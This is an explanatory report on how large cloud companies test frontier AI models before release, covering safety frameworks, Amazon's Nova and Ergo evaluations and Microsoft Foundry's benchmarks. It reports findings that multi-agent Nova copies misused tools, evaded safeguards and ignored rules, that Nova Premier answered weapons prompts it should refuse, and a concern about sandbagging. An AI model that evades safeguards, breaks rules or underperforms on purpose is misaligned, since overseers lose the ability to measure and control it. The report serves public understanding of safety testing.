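# How large technology companies test frontier AI models before release

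## What is pre-deployment testing, and why do cloud companies do it?

Pre-deployment testing is any testing of an AI model before its intended customers can use it. This report is mainly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The company that trains a model, called its developer, does most of the testing.

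Amazon, Google and Microsoft also test models, including some they did not train. Each runs a hosting platform, a cloud service that sells access to its own models and other developers'. Microsoft's is Foundry, Google's is Vertex AI and Amazon's is Bedrock. According to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026), a Bedrock customer can choose a model from Amazon or another developer and run it on the machines of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The three companies also build models, use other developers' models in their own work, and maintain an enormous amount of software that a capable model could help someone attack. Each of these activities is a reason to test, but a test that serves one may be of little use for another.

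### What a test can measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether useful or dangerous. Tests of useful capabilities are more familiar, such as checking whether a model can fix a bug or answer a customer's complaint. Amazon ran such a test on Ergo, a coding model it released on 1 December 2026. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent*, Peter DeSantis, the AWS executive who introduced Ergo, said Amazon had compared it with other models on private company data held back from training. Holding the data back matters because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well from memory. DeSantis said Ergo beat the open-weights models (models that anyone can download) in the comparison but fell short of the latest closed ones. These are Amazon's claims about its own product, though the second is unflattering.

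Dangerous capability tests cover tasks such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Testers are usually most interested in uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do something compared with the tools that person already has. A model that repeats what is in a textbook gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Some developers also set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they promise to strengthen protections or not release the model.

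Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop people from doing harm with a model. Training can teach the model to refuse certain requests. A classifier, a separate AI system, scans requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Testers check how strong these safeguards are through red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. A way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards is called a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak. A universal bypass works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works only in particular cases.

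Testers need to measure a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately, because results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other and the harm a release could do depends on both. If a model refuses to write a working attack program, its safeguards held on that occasion, but the tester has not learned whether the model could have written the program. To find out, a developer can test a version that was never trained to refuse, or switch the classifiers off. Conversely, a tester who gets past every safeguard of a model with no dangerous skill has found a real defect, but one that gives an attacker very little.

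The same skill can be both useful and dangerous. In December 2026 OpenAI offered its cybersecurity models to eligible AWS customers so that they could find exploitable flaws in their own applications and test their defences. The bank JPMorgan Chase uses the models for red teaming in the older sense of attacking one's own computer systems before somebody else does. An intruder would want the same ability. Testing how well a model finds flaws therefore can't settle whether selling it is a good idea, because that depends largely on who gets it. This is presumably why OpenAI restricts these models to customers it considers eligible.

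### From training to general release

Anthropic might, for example, plan to sell a new Claude model both directly and through cloud companies. The stages below are in their usual order, though they overlap and developers vary them.

Anthropic uses Amazon's data centres and chips to train and run its models, and Google's chips too, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports. The cloud companies are therefore involved from the start, but during training they only rent out the machines. Anthropic's own staff test snapshots of the unfinished model, mainly to see whether training is going well and whether any dangerous skill is emerging sooner than they expected.

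A second phase of training teaches the raw model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The developer's evaluators can then run the full set of capability evaluations, and its red teamers can start testing the safeguards. Most of their findings never become public, because many lead to more training and a new version of the model.

When the model is nearly finished, outsiders may test it, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and specialist evaluators invited by the developer. They often have only days or weeks, and the developer sometimes switches off some of the safeguards for them. Around the same time, the developer may grant early access, which lets selected customers or partners use the model before its general release. A large cloud company can receive the model for two purposes. Its platform engineers need it to get it running on their service,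 and its product teams and security staff may want to try it on their own work. These employees normally get the same version customers will get, with the safeguards on.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. If it does, it publishes a system card, a document reporting the model's test results and safety measures. In a general release, ordinary customers can buy access from the developer or a hosting platform. In a restricted preview, only approved organisations get access, with no set date for general release and sometimes no promise of one. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in 2026. A model can also be withdrawn after release, as Claude Fable 5 was that same year after a test by Amazon's researchers.

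### Four decisions

When a cloud company builds a model itself, it has to decide whether to release it, and the model's useful capabilities, dangerous capabilities and safeguards all affect that decision. Amazon faces this decision with Ergo and with Nova, its older family of models. Observer reports that customers can pay to run Ergo on Bedrock or download it and run it on their own machines. Amazon cannot recall a downloaded copy or put a new classifier in front of it, so any test that might have changed the decision had to come before the release.

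When another company built the model, the cloud company decides only whether to sell it. The developer has already judged the model fit for release, or is about to. The cloud company considers whether the model runs reliably on its machines, whether it meets customers' legal and security needs, and what the company would have to answer for if something went wrong. The developer also sets conditions for the cloud company. On 2 December 2026 Amazon began to offer Claude inside customers' own data centres, on equipment that AWS installs and operates. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) notes that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic, presumably because the arrangement puts Anthropic's most valuable property in customers' buildings.

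A third decision is whether to use a new model in the company's own products and work. OpenAI says AWS engineering teams use its coding tool Codex to build internal software and move code changes through review, even though Amazon makes its own coding models. Microsoft once relied on OpenAI but now uses a mix of in-house and third-party models, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Such a company mostly wants to know how often the model gets the company's own tasks right, how quickly and at what price. A mistake is usually easy to reverse because the company can go back to the old model. That is one reason to be careful about treating a firm's enthusiasm for a model at work as evidence of its safety.

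The last decision, what to repair, concerns the company's software more than the model. If a new model finds flaws in that software that earlier tools missed, other people will be able to find them once they have the same model or one as good, so early access gives the company a head start on fixing them. A strong model may find more flaws than engineers can fix at once, so the tester needs a way to prioritize them. OpenAI gives an example in describing how its models work with AWS Continuum, an Amazon security service. A flaw in a public-facing service with access to customer records may need fixing immediately, while an attacker may be unable to reach the same flaw in an isolated test environment. Continuum uses evidence such as network paths and access permissions to establish which flaws an attacker could exploit. Amazon and OpenAI sell this to customers, but a cloud company testing an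 unreleased model faces the same problem with less time.

One testing session can inform more than one of these decisions. For example, a security team looking for flaws in its own code may also discover that the model's safeguards are weak, which matters to the developer and to the people who run the platform.

### Why one company holds several roles

Anthropic made the filing for its stock-market listing public in October 2026. In it, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" all at once, Hindustan Times reports.

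Distribution is the role with the clearest link to testing. A business with an Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account can buy Claude through it. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the final prospectus put the share at about 44% for the first nine months of 2026. The share must therefore have dropped in the third quarter.

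The fees Anthropic pays cloud companies have grown faster than its sales through them. In 2025 the fees came to roughly $351 million, or about 16 cents per dollar of those sales, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's payments to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Its revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and the 48% sold through the clouds would be about $7.8 billion. The increase alone would equal about a third of that. Some of the increase may have gone to other partners, so a third is an upper-end estimate, but it suggests that the cloud companies now take well over 16 cents per dollar.

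The cloud companies also earn money by renting computing capacity to Anthropic, which has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimum for Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to about $121.3 billion in the final prospectus in November.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. Bloomberg calculated from the October filing that Amazon owned roughly 9% of the company and held loans it could convert into a further 11%. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg reports from the final prospectus. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control, and none of Amazon's or Google's shares carries a vote, so Amazon cannot use its stake to vote for or against the release of a Claude model. Any influence it has must come from its other roles, or from what its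 testers find and whom they tell.

Some of these interests conflict. If a new Claude model sells well, Amazon earns fees and rent, and its shares in Anthropic gain value. But Amazon also sells its own Nova models, and Google sells Gemini. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models and can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms. These mixed motives are also one weakness of having a potential customer test a model.

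OpenAI is in a similar position, with Microsoft as its older partner. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. According to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026), OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox brought in. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 24% in September, down from 25% in June, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI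 en un trimestre* (2026).

Later, in February 2026, Amazon announced a plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS became the only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). By August, Amazon had paid the full amount for a stake of about 5%, according to Lee (2026).

| Cloud company and developer | Stake in the developer | Computing the developer has agreed to buy | Reported by |
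|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Lichtenberg |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | At least about $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Holds shares; booked a $3.2 billion gain on them in one quarter | At least $44.9 billion | Axios; Hindustan Times |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | Infobae |
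| Amazon and OpenAI | About 5% | A further $100 billion over eight years, agreed in February 2026 | Lee; Observer |

By December 2026, OpenAI's models had been on Bedrock for less than six months. MarketBeat reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that the company planned to put its next cybersecurity model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, on Bedrock the day it launched. It is unclear how that fits with the promise that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, but a same-day launch means Amazon's engineers must have the model running before the public can use it.

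## What do Amazon, Google and Microsoft test in the models they build?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each published a policy that partly determines in advance whether they will release a model they have built. Each policy lists the dangers the company will test for, the capability thresholds it has set and what it promises to do if a model reaches one. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

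### What the three policies promise

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of 2025 sets one threshold for each of three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking, and the automation of AI research. A model reaches the weapons threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The instruction must also provide "material uplift" over public research and tools such as internet search. A model reaches the hacking threshold if it would help a "moderately skilled" person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It reaches the research threshold if it could fully replace human researchers in developing models that pose severe risks.

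These thresholds are high. For example, a model that saved a trained weapons chemist months of work would not reach Amazon's weapons threshold unless it could also guide a beginner through the whole process.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each one, it sets a threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm, and it calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Microsoft rates a model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. It describes the levels in words, without numerical cut-offs, and argues that this flexibility is useful while understanding of the risks is still developing. The table compares the policies as METR quoted them in December 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

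| | Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | CBRN weapons; hacking; automated AI research | CBRN weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) | CBRN weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
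| Levels | One critical threshold per danger | Critical Capability Levels | Low, medium, high, critical |
| Weapons threshold | A non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, with material uplift over public tools | "Low to medium resourced actors" gain enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a novel one |
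| Sets conditions for halting a release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets conditions for halting development | No | Yes | Yes |

Amazon promises to test during training, before release, and before any major update that could make a released model meaningfully more capable. METR counts Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the nine companies whose policies also cover when to test. The usual pattern is to test during training, before release, and after release.

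All three companies may still release a model that reaches a threshold. At Amazon, the team that runs the tests must report such a result to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The company then adds measures to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability and to stop intruders from stealing the model or disabling its protections, and tests the model again. Amazon's senior leaders approve the plan, review the new results and make a "go/no-go decision", in the company's words. If the protections are too weak, Amazon promises to hold the model back until it has better ones.

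The last row of the table matters most for the automation of AI research. A company could use a model to help build its successor long before selling the model, and a promise about release would not cover that use. OpenAI, by contrast, promises safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Other large companies set different limits. Meta covers only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matched existing tools might not count under that wording. But Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. Nvidia adds persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination to the usual dangers, and METR does not count Nvidia's policy among those with capability thresholds. Elon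 Musk's company xAI relies on numerical scores more than most, though it says it "may utilize" them.

xAI's refusal test also shows how much depends on what a company chooses to measure. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company describes testing whether the model was willing to assist with serious crimes, from ransomware to nuclear weapons. Such a test covers only the safeguards, not what the model could do without them.

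### How outside researchers grade the policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who oversees the work. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, along with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

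The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, so Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all fall within that range. The low scores partly reflect the standard used, since nuclear engineers have had decades to work out their methods and AI companies have had a few years. Falling short of 54% is harder to excuse, because the researchers found that a company could reach that score, three times the median, by copying the best commitment an AI company had already made on each criterion.

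Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues object to thresholds that rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. Amazon's "material uplift" and "high-value" vulnerabilities have the same weakness, because two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results put a model over the threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

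The researchers also looked for an executive specifically responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion. Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and Amazon and Google DeepMind were not among the companies credited with one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Other industries have such roles partly so that someone who does not depend on a product's launch can object to the launch.

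Stelling and colleagues accept that it can be pragmatic for companies to leave themselves discretion when the science is uncertain, but that discretion makes the policies hard to enforce. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

These grades measure companies' written policies. The researchers acknowledge that a company might test more or less thoroughly than its policy suggests. Amazon has published detailed evaluations of two of its Nova models, so readers can compare its promises with its practice.

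### Testing Nova for help with weapons

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon tested what was then its most capable model. The team began with automated benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. These cost little to run and allow a direct comparison with an older model, Nova Pro.

One benchmark has 1,681 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry relevant to weapons. The published version leaves out sensitive details, so it measures knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Nova Premier got 84% of the biology questions and 66% of the chemistry questions right, only two or three points more than Nova Pro. It improved much more on questions about practical laboratory work. On a set of 108 questions that each hide an error in a laboratory procedure, it chose the right correction 48% of the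 time, up from 34%. On a harder benchmark that requires written answers about mistakes in procedures, its score rose from 10% to 23%.

The practical questions are probably a better guide to danger than the textbook ones, because much textbook knowledge is publicly available, whereas a beginner whose experiment has failed needs someone to explain why. Amazon later added a written test of troubleshooting in virology. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that Nova Premier scored 30% and the newer Nova 2.0 Lite 29%, while expert virologists with internet access had averaged 22.1%. Amazon still placed both models below its weapons threshold.

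That threshold concerns what a person could do with the model's help, so a benchmark score cannot show whether a model has crossed it. For Nova Premier, Amazon next brought in specialists. The firm Nemesys Insights selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. It left out questions that appeared word for word in the weapons benchmark. Three experts then scored each of the model's answers blind, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, completeness and safety.

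Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts it should definitely not answer. Amazon reports a 61% failure rate on such prompts, which implies that there were about 72 in total. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness, and 4.2 for safety risk (lower is safer).

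Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons, meaning that a model would need this ability and others to guide a beginner through the whole process. That conclusion is reasonable, because the answers were accurate but had gaps. The result for the safeguards is worse, since the model answered three out of five questions it should have refused. Amazon still judged Nova Premier safe for release, relying on content filters and monitoring as well as the model's own refusals. Amazon does not say whether the filters were running during Nemesys's tests.

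Amazon described this review as exploratory and promised more rigorous ones. It was also narrow, because all the prompts were about biology rather than chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon lists uplift studies among its methods for Nova Premier, and its framework defines them as controlled trials in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with other resources, such as internet search. But nobody in this exercise attempted a task with the model's help.

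Nova 2.0 Lite came closer to this standard. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and found the model below the overall threshold. It reported nothing about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that would change the decision to release, but it found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of people's plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of the relevant topics.

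This is the clearest case in either evaluation of a test changing a product, but it is hard to judge from outside. Amazon published no figure for the improvement and didn't describe the participants' training, the tasks or the scoring, so a reader can't tell whether the model was far below the threshold or just under it. Amazon also didn't report how well the strengthened filters work.

The same finding might have had different consequences at another company. Microsoft rates a model high risk if it gives a medium-skilled person meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a known CBRN threat. Nova 2.0 Lite might have received that rating for radiological weapons, depending on who the participants were and whether the improvement extended beyond planning. Google DeepMind would have had to estimate how much additional harm to expect. Amazon's policy has only one threshold, so it required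 no action, and Amazon chose to add the extra filters.

No trial of this kind can directly test whether someone could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, since that would mean letting people try. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step. An attacker would still need to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She describes the available tests as "snapshots" of a path that nobody can test from end to end. Amazon's conclusion about its threshold therefore depends partly on judgement about steps the participants didn't take.

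### Testing Nova for hacking

Amazon tested hacking with forty "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or website, or break a code, to recover a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier showed more knowledge of computer security than Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges. It could solve easy ones, such as recognising that a file was compressed, unpacking it and reading out the text. On harder ones, it often described the right attack but failed to carry it out.

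Krishna and colleagues suggested that this reflected the model's safety training more than a lack of skill. In one challenge, Amazon's content filters stopped the model before it produced a working attack. Amazon's internal security teams also tried to make Nova Premier write malware that antivirus tools would miss, and had it search older versions of open-source programs for flaws that are known from later fixes. They concluded that its guardrails were capable.

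If Amazon attributes the model's low score to caution, the score is good evidence about the safeguards, but Amazon can't also treat it as proof that the model lacks the skill. Amazon's framework calls for a "maximal capability" evaluation to find the limits of what the model can do, followed by a separate evaluation of the safeguards.

METR noticed a similar problem when it reviewed the tests of AI research: filters had been active in some of them. It recommended repeating those tests with the safeguards off to help rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability.

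Nova 2.0 Lite did better on the 40 challenges than the two earlier models. With step-by-step guidance, it solved six (15%), compared with three (7.5%) for each earlier model. Without guidance, it solved four (10%), compared with one (2.5%). Amazon describes this as a 7.5% improvement, which makes the gain sound small. Most of the gains came on easy challenges, and the numbers are too small to establish much of a trend.

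Amazon followed this with tests on Hack The Box, a training service where people practise breaking into realistic computer networks. The testers chose private exercises whose answers the model could not have seen. The model first worked alone. Where it failed, the testers gave it more information about the situation, and finally a person worked alongside it. Amazon found a marginal improvement in attacks on cloud systems and no material help for moderately skilled attackers.

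The report is inconsistent about the threshold it tested. When describing the tests, Krishna and colleagues define the danger as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities. Amazon's framework refers to a moderately skilled person, whom a model could help much sooner. The report's conclusion returns to the framework's wording, so the verdict may well be sound, but the difference could decide whether a stronger model passed.

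### Testing Nova for AI research

The third set of tests measures whether a model could do the work of an AI researcher. Amazon used RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended engineering problems that the model works on alone. One problem is to repair a deliberately damaged language model. Nova Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages, but its submission did not run. In another problem, it had to rebuild a model using only a short list of permitted operations. It succeeded after several attempts but then made no further improvement.

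METR reviewed complete records of six of the tasks. It found that every solution either did not work or fell well short of the reference solution, and concluded that Nova Premier had not reached the threshold. METR thought more runs would almost certainly have strengthened the finding that the model could not automate research. This is the most convincing verdict on Nova Premier, because the model failed at ordinary engineering, where it was unlikely to underperform deliberately.

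Amazon also put several copies of the model into 100 simulated projects, where they had to cooperate or compete under pressure. Other AI models judged whether the copies misused tools, evaded safeguards or ignored the rules. The judges flagged 32.2% of the copies of Nova Premier, compared with 17.4% for Nova Pro. They raised at least one flag in 56% of the scenarios, up from 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon attributes the increase to the newer model's greater capability, saying that it behaves in more complex ways and so gives the judges more to flag. Its reviewers found nothing that crossed a threshold, but the thresholds measure capabilities, such as the ability to automate AI research, so a model could break rules in most of these scenarios without crossing one.

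Nova 2.0 Lite also failed several RE-Bench tasks. In one, it kept redesigning a model and never trained it. METR again agreed that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the threshold, relying mainly on records and scores from Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that its own testers had badly underestimated the model. This partly addresses METR's earlier concern about hidden ability, although METR still assessed Amazon's tests and ran none itself.

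Amazon states in its summary that external reviewers agreed Nova 2.0 Lite was safe for public release. This claim is broader than METR's published statement, which covers only automated AI research. Nemesys assessed risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon names no outside reviewer for hacking in either report.

### Why Ergo puts more weight on the tests

Both Nova evaluations list filters and monitoring among the reasons for release. Amazon runs these safeguards on its own machines, where it can block a request or add a rule within hours, but it has no such control over downloaded copies of Ergo. Customers can also fine-tune those copies, or train them further for their own purposes, and pass on the result. The licence requires customers to follow an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter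 model*, but that will not stop someone who intends to break it.

RAND's researchers tested several downloadable models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and that the models' abilities were comparable to those of frontier models. Amazon says it trains its models to withstand malicious fine-tuning. Guerra doubts that anyone can fully achieve this, and notes that closed models are not tamper-proof either. Ergo's size is some obstacle, since even the smallest version needs four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. This rules out a home computer, but probably not a well-funded group that can rent the machines.

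The argument that a downloadable model is safe to release therefore has to rest mostly on capability tests. A result like the one for radiological weapons would be much more serious in Ergo than in Nova 2.0 Lite.

Amazon's framework commits the company to publishing information about safety tests when it launches a frontier model. The launch results that Business Standard and Mint describe measure performance on useful work. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro but behind GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Kimi beat Ergo on three public coding benchmarks. None of these scores measures help with weapons, though skill at finding and fixing bugs is related to skill at exploiting them.

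The comparison with Kimi also shows a problem with Amazon's definition of uplift, which measures a model against "other publicly available research or existing tools". If a comparable model is already free to download, Amazon could argue that Ergo adds little, however dangerous both might be. Each new open model would then raise the baseline for the next one. Amazon gives internet search as its example of an existing tool, so it may not intend this reading, but the wording allows it. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that measure their risks relative to competitors, since standards could weaken across the whole industry.

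### How much Amazon's thresholds have had to do

Amazon concluded that neither Nova Premier nor Nova 2.0 Lite had crossed a threshold, but this offers limited reassurance because the models were not among the strongest available. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AI models, said they "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work. He hoped Amazon would be among the leaders within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). Ergo has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, says it keeps Amazon in the competition but "doesn’t leapfrog anyone" (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*).

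The two Nova evaluations show something about how Amazon tests but very little about how it would act on a bad result, because in both cases its leaders didn't have to choose between delaying a valuable model and trusting a new safeguard. DeSantis is presumably one of the executives who would receive the report, since his job matches the one named in the framework. He also introduced Ergo to customers. He wouldn't necessarily ignore a warning, but his two roles show why outside graders look for someone with less at stake in a launch.

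However, because the leading models keep improving, a company that trails them can still reach abilities that worried its rivals earlier. METR notes that OpenAI found one of its older products, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats before it added safeguards. Coding results can't show whether Ergo has reached that point in biology, but they suggest that Amazon should no longer expect its models to pass simply because they are weak.

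In September 2026, during a public argument over whether the industry should slow down, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that companies should release models when they are "ready and safe". Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that Amazon called for rigorous testing and warned of risks if companies did not act collectively, but did not call for a slowdown. This position fits Amazon's framework, which sets conditions for releasing a model but none for halting its development, and it leaves Amazon's own leaders to decide what counts as ready.

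## What do cloud platforms check before they offer another developer's model?

Microsoft's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mostly covers the models Microsoft builds itself. Under the February 2026 version, the company also screens another developer's model if it fine-tunes that model using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Hosting a model does not meet that condition, so Microsoft has to rely on other checks when Anthropic or xAI brings a finished model to Foundry.

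Cloud platforms check the model's answers when it runs on their own machines, its speed and cost, how customers' data is handled, and its safety. Microsoft's Foundry is the main example here because Microsoft publishes its scoring methods and has publicly criticised some of the models it sells.

After these checks, a platform can accept or reject a model outright, or it can limit who uses the model, offer it as a preview, attach conditions to its use or publish a warning beside it. In April 2026, for example, Amazon offered Claude Mythos Preview on Bedrock only to organisations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

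### Whether the model gives the same answers

A model is a very long list of numbers and the software that calculates with them. Different chips can round those numbers differently or add them in a different order. These tiny differences occasionally lead the model to choose a different next word, which may change the rest of the answer. A cloud company may also store the numbers less precisely to save memory, which can make the model slightly worse. A mistake in the software that prepares each request can harm the answers more than either.

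Engineers can test for such faults by putting many questions to both copies and comparing how often each answers correctly. Comparing two answers word for word doesn't work, because most models generate text partly at random and often answer the same question differently even on one machine.

Foundry's quality ranking might reveal a serious fault, but it isn't designed to compare a hosted model with the developer's own copy. Microsoft scores each model against the correct answers to public benchmarks. Foundry also shows developers' own scores where available, so a customer could compare the two. A small difference would prove little, however, because scores also vary with the wording of the prompts and the number of worked examples in them.

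The ranking uses eight sets of questions:

- **Reasoning:** BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR
- **Science:** GPQA, ChemBench and FrontierScience
- **General knowledge:** MMLU-Pro
- **Coding:** MBPP Plus
- **Using tools to complete a task:** the telecom part of tau2

For most questions, the model gets one point if its answer exactly matches the correct one and zero otherwise. For coding, the score is the share of its programs that pass the tests. Microsoft averages the scores within each dataset and then across datasets to get a quality index between zero and one. If all eight datasets apply, a model that improves by eight percentage points in chemistry alone gains 0.01 on the index.

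A model can therefore rank high on the list and still be weak at the task a customer cares about. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, topped the quality ranking soon after it reached Foundry, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Shortly After Debut, GPT-5.3-Codex Dominates Microsoft Foundry AI Model Leaderboard* (2026). Yet only one of the eight sets is mainly about writing code. Microsoft also publishes separate rankings for coding, mathematics and other uses, and recommends that customers start with one of those if it fits their needs.

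The questions are also public, unlike those in Amazon's coding test for Ergo, and Microsoft acknowledges that scores can drift towards the maximum as developers train on similar material. When Microsoft screens its own most advanced models for signs of danger, it uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, but it sets no such limit for the public ranking.

Even a faithful copy of a model can have different limits on a cloud platform. Microsoft's page for xAI's Grok 4.3 describes the model as accepting video, but lists only text and images as inputs on Foundry. In 2025, the launch announcement for Grok 4 gave a limit of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, while the catalogue page gave 256,000, so a customer with very long documents would have had to find out which was right.

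### Speed, capacity and price

To measure speed, Microsoft runs one trial an hour for two weeks, for a total of 336 trials with two requests each. Each request contains about 800 tokens, and the model returns about 200. Microsoft reports how long the model took on average to begin its answer and how many tokens it produced per second. It also records the slowest responses, including the time within which 99% of requests finished.

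This is a reasonable way to compare models for a single user. It is much less useful for judging capacity, because Microsoft sends the requests one after another, from one region, using artificial text. Microsoft warns that results may change with the number of simultaneous requests and the region. A retailer whose customers all open a chatbot on the same morning would need to run its own load test.

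The cost ranking assumes that a customer sends three tokens for every one the model generates. At its launch on the platform, Grok 4 cost $5.50 per million tokens sent and $27.50 per million generated, or $11 per million under Microsoft's formula. The later Grok 4.1 Fast cost $0.20 and $0.50, or about 28 cents under the formula. A customer with equal numbers of sent and generated tokens would pay $16.50 per million for Grok 4, 50% more than the estimate. Models that generate long reasoning before they answer can raise the bill in the same way.

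The time a model takes to reach the platform varies widely. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and Foundry customers got it on 24 February. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived within about a day of its release. The dates alone can't show how much of a delay is due to testing, since a cloud company may also be waiting for a contract or for spare machines.

### Who keeps the customer's data

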